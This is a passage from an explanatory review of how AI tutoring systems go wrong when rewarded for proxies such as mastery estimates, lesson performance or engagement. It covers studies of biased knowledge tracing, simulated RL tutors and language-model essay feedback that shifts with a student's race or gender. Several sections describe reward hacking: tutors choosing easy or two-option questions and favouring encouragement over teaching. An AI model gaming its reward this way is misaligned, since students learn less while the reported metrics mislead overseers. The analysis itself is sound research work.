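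The differences were much larger on some skills. On 36 of the 50, the model predicted success less often for emerging readers. The largest gap, on applying exponents, was 26 points. Some of that gap may be accurate, since emerging readers made more mistakes overall. But when Stinar and colleagues compared students who had given the same answer, right or wrong, the model still predicted success about 18 points less often for emerging readers. On a skill like this, a student who can do the maths risks being held back.

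Reweighting the data changed almost nothing, as with the Eedi data. Stinar and colleagues suggest modelling reading as a separate skill in exercises that depend on it. If a student then failed a problem because of its wording, the tutor could lower its estimate of the student's reading skill without lowering its estimate of their skill with exponents.

Dang and colleagues found that bias was concentrated in particular skills in a neural model too. On Eedi, the most accurate of their four models was more than five times as biased on its worst skill as overall. They traced this model's extra bias to a component that learns how difficult each question is. Removing it reduced the bias to the level of the other models but also eliminated the model's advantage in accuracy.

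Making a model fair on every skill would not change its objective. MATHia's records count an answer as correct only if the student gets it right on the first try without a hint. A tutor that also counted correct answers given after a hint could predict students' results equally accurately for good and poor readers, and still pass students who can't solve the problems alone.

### Raising the threshold

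The simplest fix is to require more certainty before declaring mastery. Tschiatschek and colleagues tried this with a model that assumed everyone was a fast learner. With a threshold of 0.95, slow learners acquired only 64% of the 20 skills. Raising the threshold to 0.998 increased this to 95%, but it also increased the number of exercises for fast learners from 121 to 175.

Unlike simulated students, who keep practising for as long as the tutor requires, real students run out of time or give up, so a higher mastery threshold may mean that they never pass. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) applied 12 thresholds and six student models to the records of four learning platforms and courses. Stricter thresholds did not reliably narrow the gap in later performance between students with the strongest and weakest records. Where the gap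 did narrow, this was partly because fewer of the weaker students passed, and those who did were unusually able. In the most unequal case, the strongest quarter of students reached mastery 3.26 times as often as the weakest quarter.

The same mastery threshold can also produce very different results depending on the model. On data from ASSISTments, with a threshold of 0.80, students passed 89% of the skills they practised when BKT produced the scores, and 11% when a neural model did. The neural model's score predicts whether the next answer will be correct, and even a student who knows the skill may slip. Meng and colleagues used existing records, so they can't say how a different threshold would have affected the students' learning.

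*Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*, by Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues, compared a stricter threshold with a looser one in ALEKS, a tutoring system owned by the publisher McGraw Hill. Students held to the stricter threshold spent more time and practised more. They later remembered modestly more, but this advantage shrank over time.

Raising the mastery threshold helps when the tutor collects the right evidence but stops too soon. If the tutor's evidence is correct answers given with generous hints, a higher threshold only makes students give more of those answers.

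### Estimated mastery as a reward

BKT's stopping rule in effect rewards the tutor whenever its estimate of the probability that a student knows a skill passes 0.95. Rewarding the tutor for each skill the student actually learned could require different teaching, even if the student model were perfectly accurate.

Suppose a student has time for one more exercise, and skills A and B both have a learning probability of 0.10, a guess rate of 0.20 and a slip rate of 0.10. The tutor's estimate is 0.90 for A and 0.10 for B. An exercise on A has an 83% chance of a correct answer, which would raise the estimate to 0.98 and earn the point. One exercise on B can't earn a point, because even a correct answer would raise the estimate only to 0.40. So the tutor chooses A. But the student very probably knows A already, so the exercise adds only 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 to the expected number of skills learned.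 An exercise on B would add 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09, nine times as much.

This is a small case of objective misspecification. It could affect every student equally, and a better student model wouldn't help, because the model is already correct. In Doroudi and Brunskill's first experiment, by contrast, the problem was the model, since supplying the correct models removed most of the gap.

The distinction is less clear in practice because no tutor can observe knowledge directly, so every reward for learning has to rely on an estimate. One option is to reward the rise in the estimate instead of its passing 0.95. If the student model is correct, that rise equals real learning on average, and the tutor in the example would choose skill B.

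If the model is wrong, a tutor that chooses its own questions can exploit the error. Suppose the model uses a guess rate of 0.20 for every question, but some questions offer only two options. A student who knows nothing has a 12.5% chance of getting three of these right in a row, compared with 0.8% if the guess rate really were 0.20. A tutor rewarded for high mastery estimates would get more reward by asking two-option questions, which is reward hacking. Correcting the guess rate would stop this, as would rewarding the tutor for results on a later test that it doesn't control.

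### Different feedback on the same essay

Language-model tutors can treat students differently without estimating mastery. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) told four models to act as a middle-school English teacher and comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders to help the students revise them. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Meta's Llama. Half the essays were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like hill on Mars is a natural landform.

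They then ran every essay again with one added sentence about the student, such as "The student is White" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class." The 12 descriptions brought the total to 31,200 sets of feedback. Since the essays stayed the same, systematic differences in the feedback had to come from the descriptions.

To measure the differences, Tan and colleagues found the 20 words that most distinguished the feedback for each student description, then calculated what share of the feedback these words made up. They compared the feedback for English learners and students with learning disabilities to feedback given without a student description, and the rest to feedback for a contrasting description, such as white or male.

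| Description | More common in the feedback | Less common in the feedback | Share of typical words, without and with the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learner | Spelling, grammar, vocabulary | Evidence, reasoning, counterarguments | 4.9% → 8.7% |
| Learning disability | Encouragement, simpler and shorter sentences | Analysis, reasoning | 3.3% → 6.6% |
| Black | Praise, personal experience, social issues | Evidence, claims, corrections | 1.0% → 2.9% |
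| Hispanic | Culture, family, formal English | Evidence, reasoning, counterarguments | 1.7% → 3.7% |
| Female | Affection, empathy, respect | Examples, details, data | 6.1% → 6.7% |
| Unmotivated | Enthusiasm, "let's" and "we" | Structure, clarity, nuance | 5.8% → 10.1% |
| Low-achieving | Errors, direct instructions | Depth, nuance, potential | 10.6% → 13.0% |

One model's feedback to a supposedly Black student included "Your personal story is powerful!", while white students more often got requests for specific evidence from the article. Girls got comments such as "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!", while boys got requests for more evidence and reasoning. Earlier research found that human teachers, especially white ones, similarly gave minority students more praise and less criticism, sometimes for fear of seeming racist.

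The percentages are more useful for describing the shift than for testing it. Tan and colleagues chose words that were typical of each description and then counted them in the same feedback, which guaranteed some increase. No students read the comments, so the harm is an inference, though a reasonable one, because a student who hears about spelling and never about evidence has less chance of learning to argue. The models are also old. Sparks (2026), in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race*, notes that the study did not include the newest ones available in June. In EduFair-Bench, though, the more capable tutors were less consistent.

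The obvious fix is to leave out the description of the student. Sparks describes a Texas teacher, Katrina Sacurom, who omits students' backgrounds from the prompt and gives the model a marking rubric and a goal, such as writing four or five sentences instead of one to three. This should remove most of the difference. When Tan and colleagues gave the models only a name associated with a particular race or gender, the effects were smaller and less consistent, but they didn't disappear. Models can also infer a student's background from the writing itself. Some descriptions are useful, too. A student who is still learning English may well need help with grammar, though it shouldn't crowd out comments on the argument.

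Withholding descriptions of students also doesn't improve the standard feedback. Even with no description, about one word in ten came from the list typical of feedback to low achievers, which includes "should", "error" and "spelling". Tan told The Hechinger Report, an education news site, that this standard feedback was rather discouraging and focused on corrections. If a school withheld every description, all its students would get this feedback, and a comparison between groups would show no problem. To get comments that develop students' arguments, someone would have to change the instructions that go with every essay.

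## Tutors and teachers judged on immediate performance

A tutor can count correct answers during a lesson, but only a later test can show what students still know. Designers are therefore tempted to use the early answers as a stand-in for lasting knowledge. This can harm students, because the teaching that produces the most correct answers in a lesson often isn't the teaching that leaves them knowing the most a month later. Sometimes the two measures rank teaching methods in opposite orders.

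### Performance and learning

*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines "performance" as the temporary changes in knowledge or behaviour that a teacher can observe during or immediately after practice. It defines "learning" as the relatively permanent changes that let people remember something after a long gap or use it in a new setting.

Their review includes an experiment in which Rohrer and Taylor taught students to calculate the volumes of four kinds of object. Some students did all the problems on one kind before starting the next, while others did the problems in mixed order. Those who worked on one kind at a time solved more problems during practice, but those who had practised in mixed order solved more a week later. Practice scores are a hackable proxy here, in Skalse and colleagues' terms, because switching from mixed order to one kind at a time raises the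 scores but lowers how much students retain.

Help during practice can improve performance at the time but worsen it later. In a joystick-tracking task, people whose hands an instructor guided did better in training than people who practised alone, but worse six weeks later. Similarly, students who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse in a later exam taken without it.

The size of the reversal varies. Thompson, Wenger and Bartling compared repeated study with repeated testing. After five minutes, people who had only studied recalled 50% of the material and people who had taken tests recalled 28%. Two days later, the tested group was barely ahead, with 25% against 23%. In a similar experiment with a one-week delay, people who had only studied forgot roughly 75% of what they could recall after five minutes, while people who had taken tests forgot roughly 30%.

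Bjork developed a theory with Elizabeth Bjork that would explain why harder practice teaches more. In the theory, each memory has two strengths. Retrieval strength is how easily a person can recall it now, and it determines performance. Storage strength is how firmly the memory is connected to other things the person knows, and it slows later forgetting. Practice adds less storage strength when the memory is already easy to retrieve, so repeating a word five times in a minute produces four easy successes and little lasting benefit. Recalling the word after partly forgetting it takes more effort and has more lasting benefit.

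*Maintenance of Foreign Language Vocabulary and the Spacing Effect* (Bahrick et al., 1993) reports a nine-year study of how the spacing of practice affected four people's retention of 300 foreign words. Thirteen sessions 56 days apart led to about as much retention as 26 sessions 14 days apart. The longer gaps slowed learning slightly during training, so a tutor that chose a schedule by its students' progress in training would have favoured the 14-day gaps, which required twice as many sessions.

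Difficulty helps only if the student can overcome it, so a tutor that maximised errors would also have the wrong objective. Soderstrom and Bjork note that a difficulty can become undesirable when people fail to recall something during practice, although in some experiments even wrong guesses helped people remember the answer they were then shown.

Designers also can't solve the problem by asking students which method works. In one survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 93% of students said cramming study into one block was better for learning than spacing it out. In an experiment, people learned to recognise painters' styles either one painter at a time or with the painters mixed together. Mixing led to better results, but even after taking the test, most people said that seeing one painter at a time had helped them more.

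### Atkinson's vocabulary lessons

Atkinson's German lessons avoided this problem because they were judged only on a test a week later. *Optimizing the Learning of a Second-Language Vocabulary* (Atkinson, 1972) describes the experiment in full. The 120 participants were Stanford undergraduates who had never studied German, and Atkinson randomly assigned 30 to each of four methods for choosing the next word. In one of the four, a second version of the policy treated all the words as equally difficult.

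| What chose the next word | Rank by correct answers during the lesson | Correct a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | 38% |
| Policy that treated all words as equally difficult | 2 | 54% |
| The student | 3 | 58% |
| Policy that allowed for each word's difficulty | 4 | 79% |

The ranking of the four methods reversed completely. Anyone judging them by the lesson alone would have chosen random order and rejected the policy that taught twice as many words. The swap between the middle two methods matters less because they were close together both times.

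Atkinson had expected the reversal, since a good policy spends the lesson on words the student doesn't know. The errors may only have been a sign that practice was going to those words, so this experiment doesn't show that making errors helped the students, in the way that difficult practice helps in Soderstrom and Bjork's examples.

Under Atkinson's model, a tutor with the opposite objective, maximising correct answers during the lesson, could have taught students very little. The model assumes that a student always translates a known word correctly and never gets an unknown one right. The words came in seven lists of 12, and each list appeared 48 times. If a student started out knowing none of them, the tutor's best strategy would be to teach one word from each list and test that same word every time the list returned. The student would get almost everything right but leave knowing at most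 seven words, about 8% of the vocabulary. Random practice led to 38%. The tutor could treat every student this way and still predict all their answers accurately.

The right objective was not enough for good teaching, though. Both versions of the policy aimed at the delayed test and assumed the same process of learning and forgetting. The first used the same five parameters for every word. The second used five separate parameters for each word, 420 in all, which Atkinson had estimated from a pilot study. Using separate parameters raised the score from 54% to 79%. Students who chose their own words, with advice to pick ones they didn't know, did slightly better than those taught by the first version.

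Neither version allowed for differences between students. Atkinson expected that modelling these differences would raise scores further. It might also have made the lessons fairer, since using the same parameters for fast and slow learners made mastery estimates unequal in Doroudi and Brunskill's simulations.

### Faster answers as a goal

In *ADVISOR*, Beck, Woolf and Beal (2000) describe a system that learned a teaching policy for whatever objective the user chose. They hoped this would make intelligent tutors cheaper to build. One program used records of earlier students to simulate how a student would respond. A second used RL to find a policy by practising on this simulated student.

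In the trial with real students, the goal was to minimise the time they took per problem in an arithmetic tutor called AnimalWatch. ADVISOR's students solved problems faster than students using the ordinary version. But Beck and colleagues compared solving times, which can't establish whether ADVISOR's students learned more arithmetic.

Students work faster when they understand a method, but also when the problems are easy or the hints give away most of the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an easy problem takes 20 seconds and raises mastery by 0.001, while a hard one takes 60 seconds and raises it by 0.01. A tutor that minimises time per problem will set easy ones. In half an hour, a student will solve 90 of them and gain 0.09, compared with 0.30 from 30 hard problems. Rewarding mastery gained per minute would make the tutor choose the hard ones.

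ADVISOR takes its goal as an input, so the goal can be changed, but a policy can pursue a goal only if the simulated student can predict progress towards it. Records of how quickly and correctly students answered don't include what they remembered later, so someone would first have to give delayed tests and train the student model on the results. A fairness audit of solving times wouldn't reveal the need for this, since every group could become equally fast without learning more.

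### A simulated student who never forgets

*PedagoReLearn* (Hallmark, 2026) studied a tutor whose simulated student could not forget. The student has a mastery level from 0 to 3 for each concept. At every step, the tutor can teach, quiz or review. Successful steps raise mastery, and nothing lowers it. A lesson ends when every concept reaches level 3, or after 100 steps.

The tutor lost 1 point per step, gained 1 for each correct quiz answer, lost 0.2 for each wrong one and received 500 when the student had mastered everything. It learned its policy by trial and error over 2,000 lessons, and Hallmark repeated the training ten times. One version could see only a summary of the student's progress, and the other could see the level of each concept. For comparison, a fixed tutor cycled through teaching, quizzing and reviewing.

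| | Fixed cycle | Trained, summary only | Trained, each concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to mastery | 37.33 | 25.25 | 26.14 |
| Quizzes, share of steps | 33.3% | 36.1% | 38.6% |
| Reviews, share of steps | 33.3% | 30.7% | 29.5% |
| Quizzes per lesson | 12.4 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Reviews per lesson | 12.4 | 7.8 | 7.7 |

The last two rows are the shares multiplied by the number of steps. The trained policy favours quizzes only slightly, by at most about five percentage points above an equal share, although Hallmark calls it "quiz-dominant". The trained tutors give fewer quizzes than the fixed one because their lessons are shorter. The larger change is in reviews, which fall by more than a third.

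Hallmark attributes the preference for quizzes to the extra point for a correct answer, but the reward for finishing influences the overall policy more. Training discounted future rewards by 10% per step, so at the start of a 25-step lesson the 500-point bonus for finishing is worth about 40. Finishing one step sooner adds about 4, which is more than a correct quiz answer earns, and this gain grows as the end approaches. The quiz point can therefore affect the tutor's choice mainly when a quiz would move the student on about as fast as the alternatives.

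Leaving out forgetting makes reviews look like a waste of time. Suppose one review at the end of a lesson raises a real student's chance of still knowing everything a week later from 50% to 80%. If the tutor received its 500 points for success on a test at that later date, the review would gain it 150 points on average, before a 1-point deduction. In Hallmark's simulation, the student never forgets, so the tutor only loses a point by reviewing.

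The objective and the student model are both wrong here, and correcting only one may not help. If the tutor received the bonus for a test a week later but the simulated student still never forgot, reviews would still add nothing, because the student would pass without them. If the student could forget but the lesson still ended with a bonus at the moment of mastery, the tutor would gain nothing by preventing later forgetting. Hallmark proposes adding forgetting to the simulation and rewarding mastery that lasts. The tutor would also need to track how long ago the student last recalled each concept, and give more weight to recall after a gap.

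The experiment is weaker evidence of harm than of how a reward shapes a policy. No real students took part. Quizzes are also a form of recall practice, which Soderstrom and Bjork recommend, so a policy with more quizzes and better spacing might teach well. Some of the figures are also odd. A tutor choosing at random took exactly 37.33 steps, the same as the fixed cycle, with no variation between runs. The trained tutors' reported total reward is about 125, but a tutor whose student masters everything in 25 steps should earn almost 500.

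### Professors at the Air Force Academy

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, found a conflict between immediate and later results among human teachers. They used the records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy, where everyone must take core courses in maths, science and engineering. The main analysis covers introductory calculus, taught by about 90 professors, and the later courses that require it.

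Carrell and West estimated how each professor affected students' scores in introductory calculus, compared with similar students taught by other professors, and how those students then did in later courses, such as aeronautics, taught by different professors. A professor one standard deviation above average raised calculus scores by about 5% of a standard deviation, or roughly 0.6 percentage points on the course mark. The effect on later courses was about as large.

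The professors whose students did well in the current course were not generally those whose students did well in later courses. The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked seventh for results in calculus and sixth for student ratings. Students of professors with more than three years' experience did worse in the current course, by 0.79 standard deviations of the professors' effects, but better in later courses, by 0.66.

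The strength of the conflict between the two effects is less certain. Carrell and West estimate a negative covariance between them, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.15, but it is not statistically different from zero. Their rankings of professors on the two measures correlate much more strongly, at −0.68, but those rankings use estimates that the statistical model has smoothed to reduce noise, and smoothing can strengthen a correlation. The findings on experience and ratings rely on the same smoothed estimates. The data are therefore a good reason not to use calculus results as a measure of lasting learning, but they don't firmly establish that professors who raise those results harm their students later.

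On all six student rating questions that Carrell and West report, professors with higher ratings had better results in calculus and worse results in later courses. On the question about how much students had learned, a professor who scored one point higher had an effect on current results that was 0.59 standard deviations better and an effect on later results that was 0.47 worse, though the second figure is only weakly significant. In a 2008 version of the paper that covered more subjects, Carrell and West concluded more mildly that ratings were "poor predictors" of later achievement.

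### What random assignment can establish

At the Academy, the registrar assigned students to classes at random once they had been placed at the right level, and they couldn't choose their professors. At most universities, a comparison like this could be misleading, because ambitious students might seek out demanding professors and then do well in later courses because of their ambition. Carrell and West checked that the assignment was random by comparing each class with 10,000 simulated ones, and found almost no sign that able students were concentrated in particular classes. They also tested whether professors of later courses appeared to affect their students' earlier calculus marks, which would have been a sign of hidden sorting, and the estimated effect was almost zero.

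Other rules at the Academy exclude two more explanations. All calculus students took the same exams, and one professor marked question 1 for everyone while another marked question 2, so a lenient professor couldn't inflate the marks of one class. Students also had to take the later courses however they did in calculus, so weak students couldn't leave the comparison by choosing another subject.

Random assignment makes the classes comparable, but it doesn't show which part of a professor's teaching made the difference. Professors saw the exam in advance, so less experienced ones may have taught closely to it while others spent time on ideas that helped students in later courses. Or students who did well because their professor prepared them for a particular exam may have got into the habit of studying less, expecting later courses to be as easy. Carrell and West also mention a "more cynical"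 explanation, that students disappointed by their calculus grade worked harder afterwards to make up for it. In that case, better results in later courses wouldn't mean that the calculus teaching had been deeper.

The findings on experience have even more possible explanations, because experience was not randomly assigned. Besides having taught longer, experienced professors at the Academy might differ in other ways from the younger ones, many of whom were military officers with master's degrees.

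These explanations suggest different fixes. If professors teach to an exam they have seen, each exam could use entirely new questions, an idea Carrell and West take from a pay scheme by Barlevy and Neal. New questions would make coaching harder, but students could still forget the material soon afterwards. Judging professors by their students' results in later courses would detect this forgetting, but it would mean a long wait, and the effects are too small to measure precisely for one professor. If the later improvement came from disappointed students working harder, rewarding professors for it could even encourage bad calculus teaching.

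## Engagement rewards in a simulated tutor and in the logs of two platforms

A correct answer during a lesson is some evidence that a student knows the material. Session length, return visits and completed tasks are weaker evidence, but software records them easily, so designers may be tempted to reward a tutor for them. In April 2026, Olukola and Rahimi published a simulation of a tutor rewarded this way. The two-group example took its figures for encouragement from this simulation. The simulated tutor, SmartTutor, has eight actions instead of two and has to learn by trial and error how much reward each one brings.

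### The simulated tutor

SmartTutor teaches 27 Python concepts, from variable assignment to class inheritance. All but the first have prerequisites. The simulated student has a mastery level between 0 and 1 for each concept, and the tutor's actions can change both mastery and engagement. Encouragement gives the largest boost to engagement, 0.8 units, and never changes mastery. Each action also has a score for cognitive demand, or how much thinking it requires of the student, from 0 for encouragement to 1 for a challenge problem.

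The tutor is a contextual bandit, a simple form of RL that learns which action earns the largest immediate reward in each situation. Like Atkinson's policy, it doesn't plan ahead.

Simulated students came in three profiles. Struggling students start at a mastery level of 0.05 and gain 0.8 times as much from each action as average students, who start at 0.15. Advanced students start at 0.30 and gain 1.2 times as much. Olukola and Rahimi compared four versions of the tutor:

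- The engagement tutor earns reward only for engagement.
- The mastery tutor earns reward only for rises in mastery.
- The mixed tutor's reward gives engagement a weight of 30%, mastery 50%, and the pedagogical appropriateness of the action 20%.
- The constrained tutor has the same mixed reward, but two rules limit which actions it can take.

Each version taught ten sessions of 150 interactions with each profile, which makes 4,500 interactions per version and 18,000 in all. The table gives the share of interactions in which each version chose each action.

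| Action (cognitive demand) | Engagement tutor | Mastery tutor | Mixed tutor | Constrained tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement (0) | 25.8% | 1.9% | 32.6% | 12.2% |
| Simple explanation (0.2) | 16.6% | 27.3% | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| Hint (0.3) | 26.8% | 7.5% | 6.2% | 14.2% |
| Detailed explanation (0.4) | 3.3% | 40.2% | 5.7% | 13.5% |
| Assessment question (0.5) | 2.6% | 2.7% | 5.0% | 10.9% |
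| Example (0.5) | 20.6% | 11.0% | 30.0% | 18.4% |
| Exercise (0.8) | 3.1% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| Challenge (1.0) | 1.3% | 5.7% | 2.8% | 8.6% |

The engagement tutor spent 69% of its turns on the three least demanding actions and set an exercise or a challenge in only 4%. The mastery tutor almost never encouraged students, but it spent two-thirds of its turns explaining. Soderstrom and Bjork's review of recall practice gives reason to doubt that so much explaining would serve real students well. The simulation couldn't show a difference in retention because it has no delayed test.

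Surprisingly, the mixed tutor encouraged students more than any other version did, even though half the weight in its reward was on mastery.

### Why a 50% weight on mastery failed

The weights apply to quantities that Olukola and Rahimi had already rescaled. They multiplied engagement by 3 and mastery by 100, since a single action raises mastery by only about 0.01. One turn of encouragement therefore earns the mixed tutor

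$$0.3 \times 0.8 \times 3 = 0.72$$

from engagement, while an action that raises mastery by 0.01 earns

$$0.5 \times 0.01 \times 100 = 0.50$$

from mastery. Teaching can still win if it also raises engagement by about 0.25 units or more. Olukola and Rahimi put the contribution of encouragement at 0.24, but this figure leaves out the multiplication by 3. If it were right, encouragement would earn less than half as much as teaching, and the mixed tutor's behaviour would be hard to explain.

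Teaching probably earned even less than 0.50. The mastery tutor collected a reward of 47.5 over 150 interactions, or 0.32 per interaction, which corresponds to an average mastery gain of 0.0032. The mixed reward for a gain of that size is 0.16. If the teaching action produces no engagement of its own, the weight on mastery would have to be 7.5 times the weight on engagement to make up for this, but in the mixed reward it was 1.7 times.

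The last 20% of the reward adds 0.1 for an appropriate action and subtracts 0.2 for an inappropriate one, so it can shift the comparison by at most 0.3. That could reverse a choice between 0.72 and 0.50, but not one between 0.72 and 0.16.

So a 50% weight on mastery doesn't mean mastery supplies half the reward. A designer could check this before deployment by adding up how much each component contributes in a trial run. Olukola and Rahimi tested only one set of weights, so their results don't show how small the weight on engagement would have to be.

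The arithmetic explains why the mixed tutor encouraged students so often, but not why it did so more often than the engagement tutor, whose reward favoured encouragement even more. The difference may be due to chance. In a further experiment, Olukola and Rahimi removed a rule from the constrained tutor, and in some sessions it used a single action for about 90% of the 150 interactions. If the mixed tutor behaved the same way, two more sessions out of 30 spent mostly on encouragement would account for most of the seven-point difference.

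### Four rules and an index

Olukola and Rahimi conclude that a better reward may not be enough, and that a tutor should also have to satisfy four constraints.

1. Structural safety: the tutor presents a concept only if the student's mastery of every prerequisite is at least 0.5.
2. Progress safety: over any 10 interactions, mastery rises by at least 0.0023 on average across the concepts that the student is ready for but hasn't yet mastered.
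3. Behavioural safety: over any 10 interactions, the average cognitive demand is at least 0.4.
4. Alignment safety: after the first 10 interactions, the total engagement reward is never more than 1.2 times the total mastery reward, once both are on the same scale.

The constrained tutor's software enforces the prerequisite rule and the demand rule by removing forbidden actions before the tutor chooses. For the other two rules, Olukola and Rahimi only measured how often each tutor broke them.

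The demand rule limits encouragement but doesn't rule it out. A tutor that gives six turns of encouragement and four challenges complies, because the average demand is exactly 0.4. A tutor could also meet the rule by setting hard exercises on concepts the student has already mastered, which Olukola and Rahimi give as a reason for a separate progress rule.

To compare the tutors, they define a Reward Hacking Severity Index:

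$$\text{RHSI} = \frac{V}{V_{\max}} \times \sqrt{\frac{v_2^2 + v_3^2 + v_4^2}{3}}.$$

Here $V$ is the tutor's average total reward per session, and $V_{\max}$ is the highest average among the tutors, the engagement tutor's 148.84. The terms $v_2$, $v_3$ and $v_4$ are the shares of checks in which the tutor broke the progress, demand and alignment rules, respectively. The prerequisite rule doesn't count towards the index. Because of the multiplication, a tutor has a high index only if it both earns a lot of reward and often breaks these rules.

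The mixed tutor's reward ratio is 77.95 / 148.84 = 0.524. The tutor broke the three rules in 51.7%, 58.0% and 70.4% of checks, so the square root is about 0.605. The index is therefore 0.524 × 0.605 = 0.317.

| | Engagement tutor | Mixed tutor | Mastery tutor | Constrained tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 148.84 | 77.95 | 47.52 | 64.42 |
| Broke the progress rule | 53.8% | 51.7% | 25.0% | 21.4% |
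| Broke the demand rule | 70.8% | 58.0% | 39.1% | 5.8% |
| Broke the alignment rule | 67.7% | 70.4% | 32.9% | 34.5% |
| Severity index | 0.645 | 0.317 | 0.105 | 0.102 |

Olukola and Rahimi then removed the constrained tutor's enforced rules one at a time. The tutor's index rose from 0.102 to 0.264 without the demand rule and to 0.240 without the prerequisite rule. Although the last two values don't differ significantly, Olukola and Rahimi consider the demand rule the more important safeguard because the tutor began repeating one action without it.

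Without the prerequisite rule, the tutor broke the demand rule in 60.4% of checks, even though the software was still supposed to enforce it. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that the prerequisite rule had kept the tutor's actions varied, but a working filter should block undemanding sequences however little the actions vary. Removing the prerequisite rule may have disabled both rules, in which case the experiment can't show how much each contributes.

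### How much the index can support

The constrained tutor's score depends partly on the demand rule, which only that tutor had to obey. Without that rule in the formula, the mastery tutor scores 0.093 and the constrained tutor 0.124, which reverses their order.

Even that comparison is doubtful, because each tutor's total reward is in its own units. The mastery tutor's 47.52 is a sum of mastery gains multiplied by 100. If Olukola and Rahimi had multiplied by 200 instead, its index would have doubled to 0.21 for the same teaching. A higher total means that the mastery tutor's students learned more, yet it also raises the index. The rates at which the tutors broke each rule are easier to interpret, but the mastery tutor's 25% on the progress rule follows from the threshold, which Olukola and Rahimi set at the 25th percentile of its results.

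Olukola and Rahimi also calculated the index separately for each session. The mastery and constrained tutors did not differ significantly (p = 0.072), but this doesn't show that they are equally safe, since a test with 30 sessions per tutor could easily have missed a small difference. Their order also depends on the demand threshold. When Olukola and Rahimi recalculated the index for 20 combinations of threshold and window length, the mastery tutor ranked ahead in nine, including every one with a threshold of 0.45 or more.

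Another problem is that some sessions must have scored above 1, although Olukola and Rahimi say that the index always lies between 0 and 1. For the engagement tutor, they report a mean of 0.737 and a standard deviation of 0.615. With that mean, 30 values between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.45. The likely reason is that $V_{\max}$ is an average over sessions, so any session in which the engagement tutor earned more than 148.84 would have a reward ratio above 1. This makes the averages hard to interpret, but it probably doesn't change the broad ranking. The median session scored 0.435 for the engagement tutor and 0.091 for the constrained tutor, and the engagement tutor had the highest index in all 20 combinations.

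The largest limitation is that the simulation assumes encouragement teaches nothing. Once a simulation contains an action that raises engagement and teaches nothing, a reward for engagement will favour it. The experiment usefully shows that the mixed reward didn't prevent this, and that removing engagement from the reward nearly did. It can't show how much real encouragement helps or harms students, who might give up without it. Companies such as Duolingo defend engagement as a goal on similar grounds.

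### More learning and a wider gap

The table below gives the average rise in mastery per concept over a session, and the difference between advanced and struggling students.

| | Struggling | Average | Advanced | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement tutor | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Mixed tutor | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| Mastery tutor | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| Constrained tutor | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.009 |

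As in the two-group example, the engagement tutor has the smallest gap, although here it does teach a little. Students of every profile gained more on average with the constrained tutor, but the advanced students gained far more (0.009) than the struggling ones (0.002).

The profiles are starting levels and learning speeds that Olukola and Rahimi chose, not protected groups such as those based on race or sex. They did not test whether the gap differs between tutors. It is also uncertain whether each profile really gained more with the constrained tutor, because none of the three differences is statistically significant after their correction for multiple comparisons.

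Some of the gap is also built into the simulation. Advanced students gain 1.5 times as much from each action as struggling students, and with the mastery tutor they learned exactly 1.5 times as much. Real differences in learning speed may be smaller. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali's *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”* found strong support, in a large and diverse sample, for an earlier finding that students who use educational software learn at very similar rates. If so, struggling students mainly need more practice, which a tutor that maximises engagement would be slow to give them.

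All the gains are small. No struggling student mastered a single concept (reached 0.7) with any tutor. With the constrained tutor, struggling students gained an average of 0.013 per concept, or about 0.35 in total over all 27 concepts. Even if all of that gain had gone to the first concept, assigning variables, it would have raised mastery from 0.05 to only 0.40. The prerequisite rule unlocks the second concept at 0.5, so struggling students must have spent all 150 interactions on the first. A school could not detect this from the index or the gap in gains.

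Olukola and Rahimi write that the mixed tutor's failure seems to lie in its behaviour and not in how much its students learned, because gains with the mixed and constrained tutors were not significantly different. But average gains were 30% to 42% higher with the constrained tutor, depending on the profile. The rows for the mixed and mastery tutors also appear to be swapped in their statistical appendix, as the listed differences match the average gains only if the labels are switched. With the labels switched, the comparison between the mixed and constrained tutors for average students has a p-value of 0.046. This is still not significant after their statistical correction, but it leaves little support for the idea that the mixed tutor's students learned just as much.

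### Correct answers without an upgrade

A simulation can't show whether real platforms have this problem. In a companion paper, *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) looked for it in data from two platforms. The Junyi Academy data cover 72,758 students working on maths exercises on a Taiwanese learning platform. XES3G5M, a public dataset, covers 14,453 students on a Chinese maths tutoring platform. Together the datasets contain more than 21 million interactions, but after filtering, the analysis used about 541,000 (2.5%).

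In the logs of two platforms, Olukola and Rahimi counted correct answers that came without a rise in mastery, which they regard as engagement without learning. They found 90,485 such answers among 340,988 interactions on Junyi (26.5%) and 6,269 among 199,605 on XES3G5M (3.1%). They say this confirms that the reward hacking in their simulations is "directly observable" on real platforms.

The two percentages measure different things. Junyi's software records when a student moves up a level. The analysis had no such record for XES3G5M, so Olukola and Rahimi estimated mastery from the student's answers, using a running average that moves 8% of the way towards 1 after each correct answer. Every correct answer therefore raises the estimate, unless it has already reached 1. The 3.1% must be answers after which the rise was too small to count, and the rise is smallest for students whose estimates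 are already high.

On Junyi, about 65% of the answers were correct, so roughly two in five correct answers came without an upgrade. Mastery systems usually require several correct answers before an upgrade, so this is not alarming in itself. In the earlier BKT example, a student reached mastery after three correct answers in a row, so the first two came without a declaration of mastery even though nothing had gone wrong. Khan Academy, which provided the open-source code for the original Junyi platform, currently counts a student as "familiar" with a skill after a whole exercise with 70% to 99% of the questions correct.

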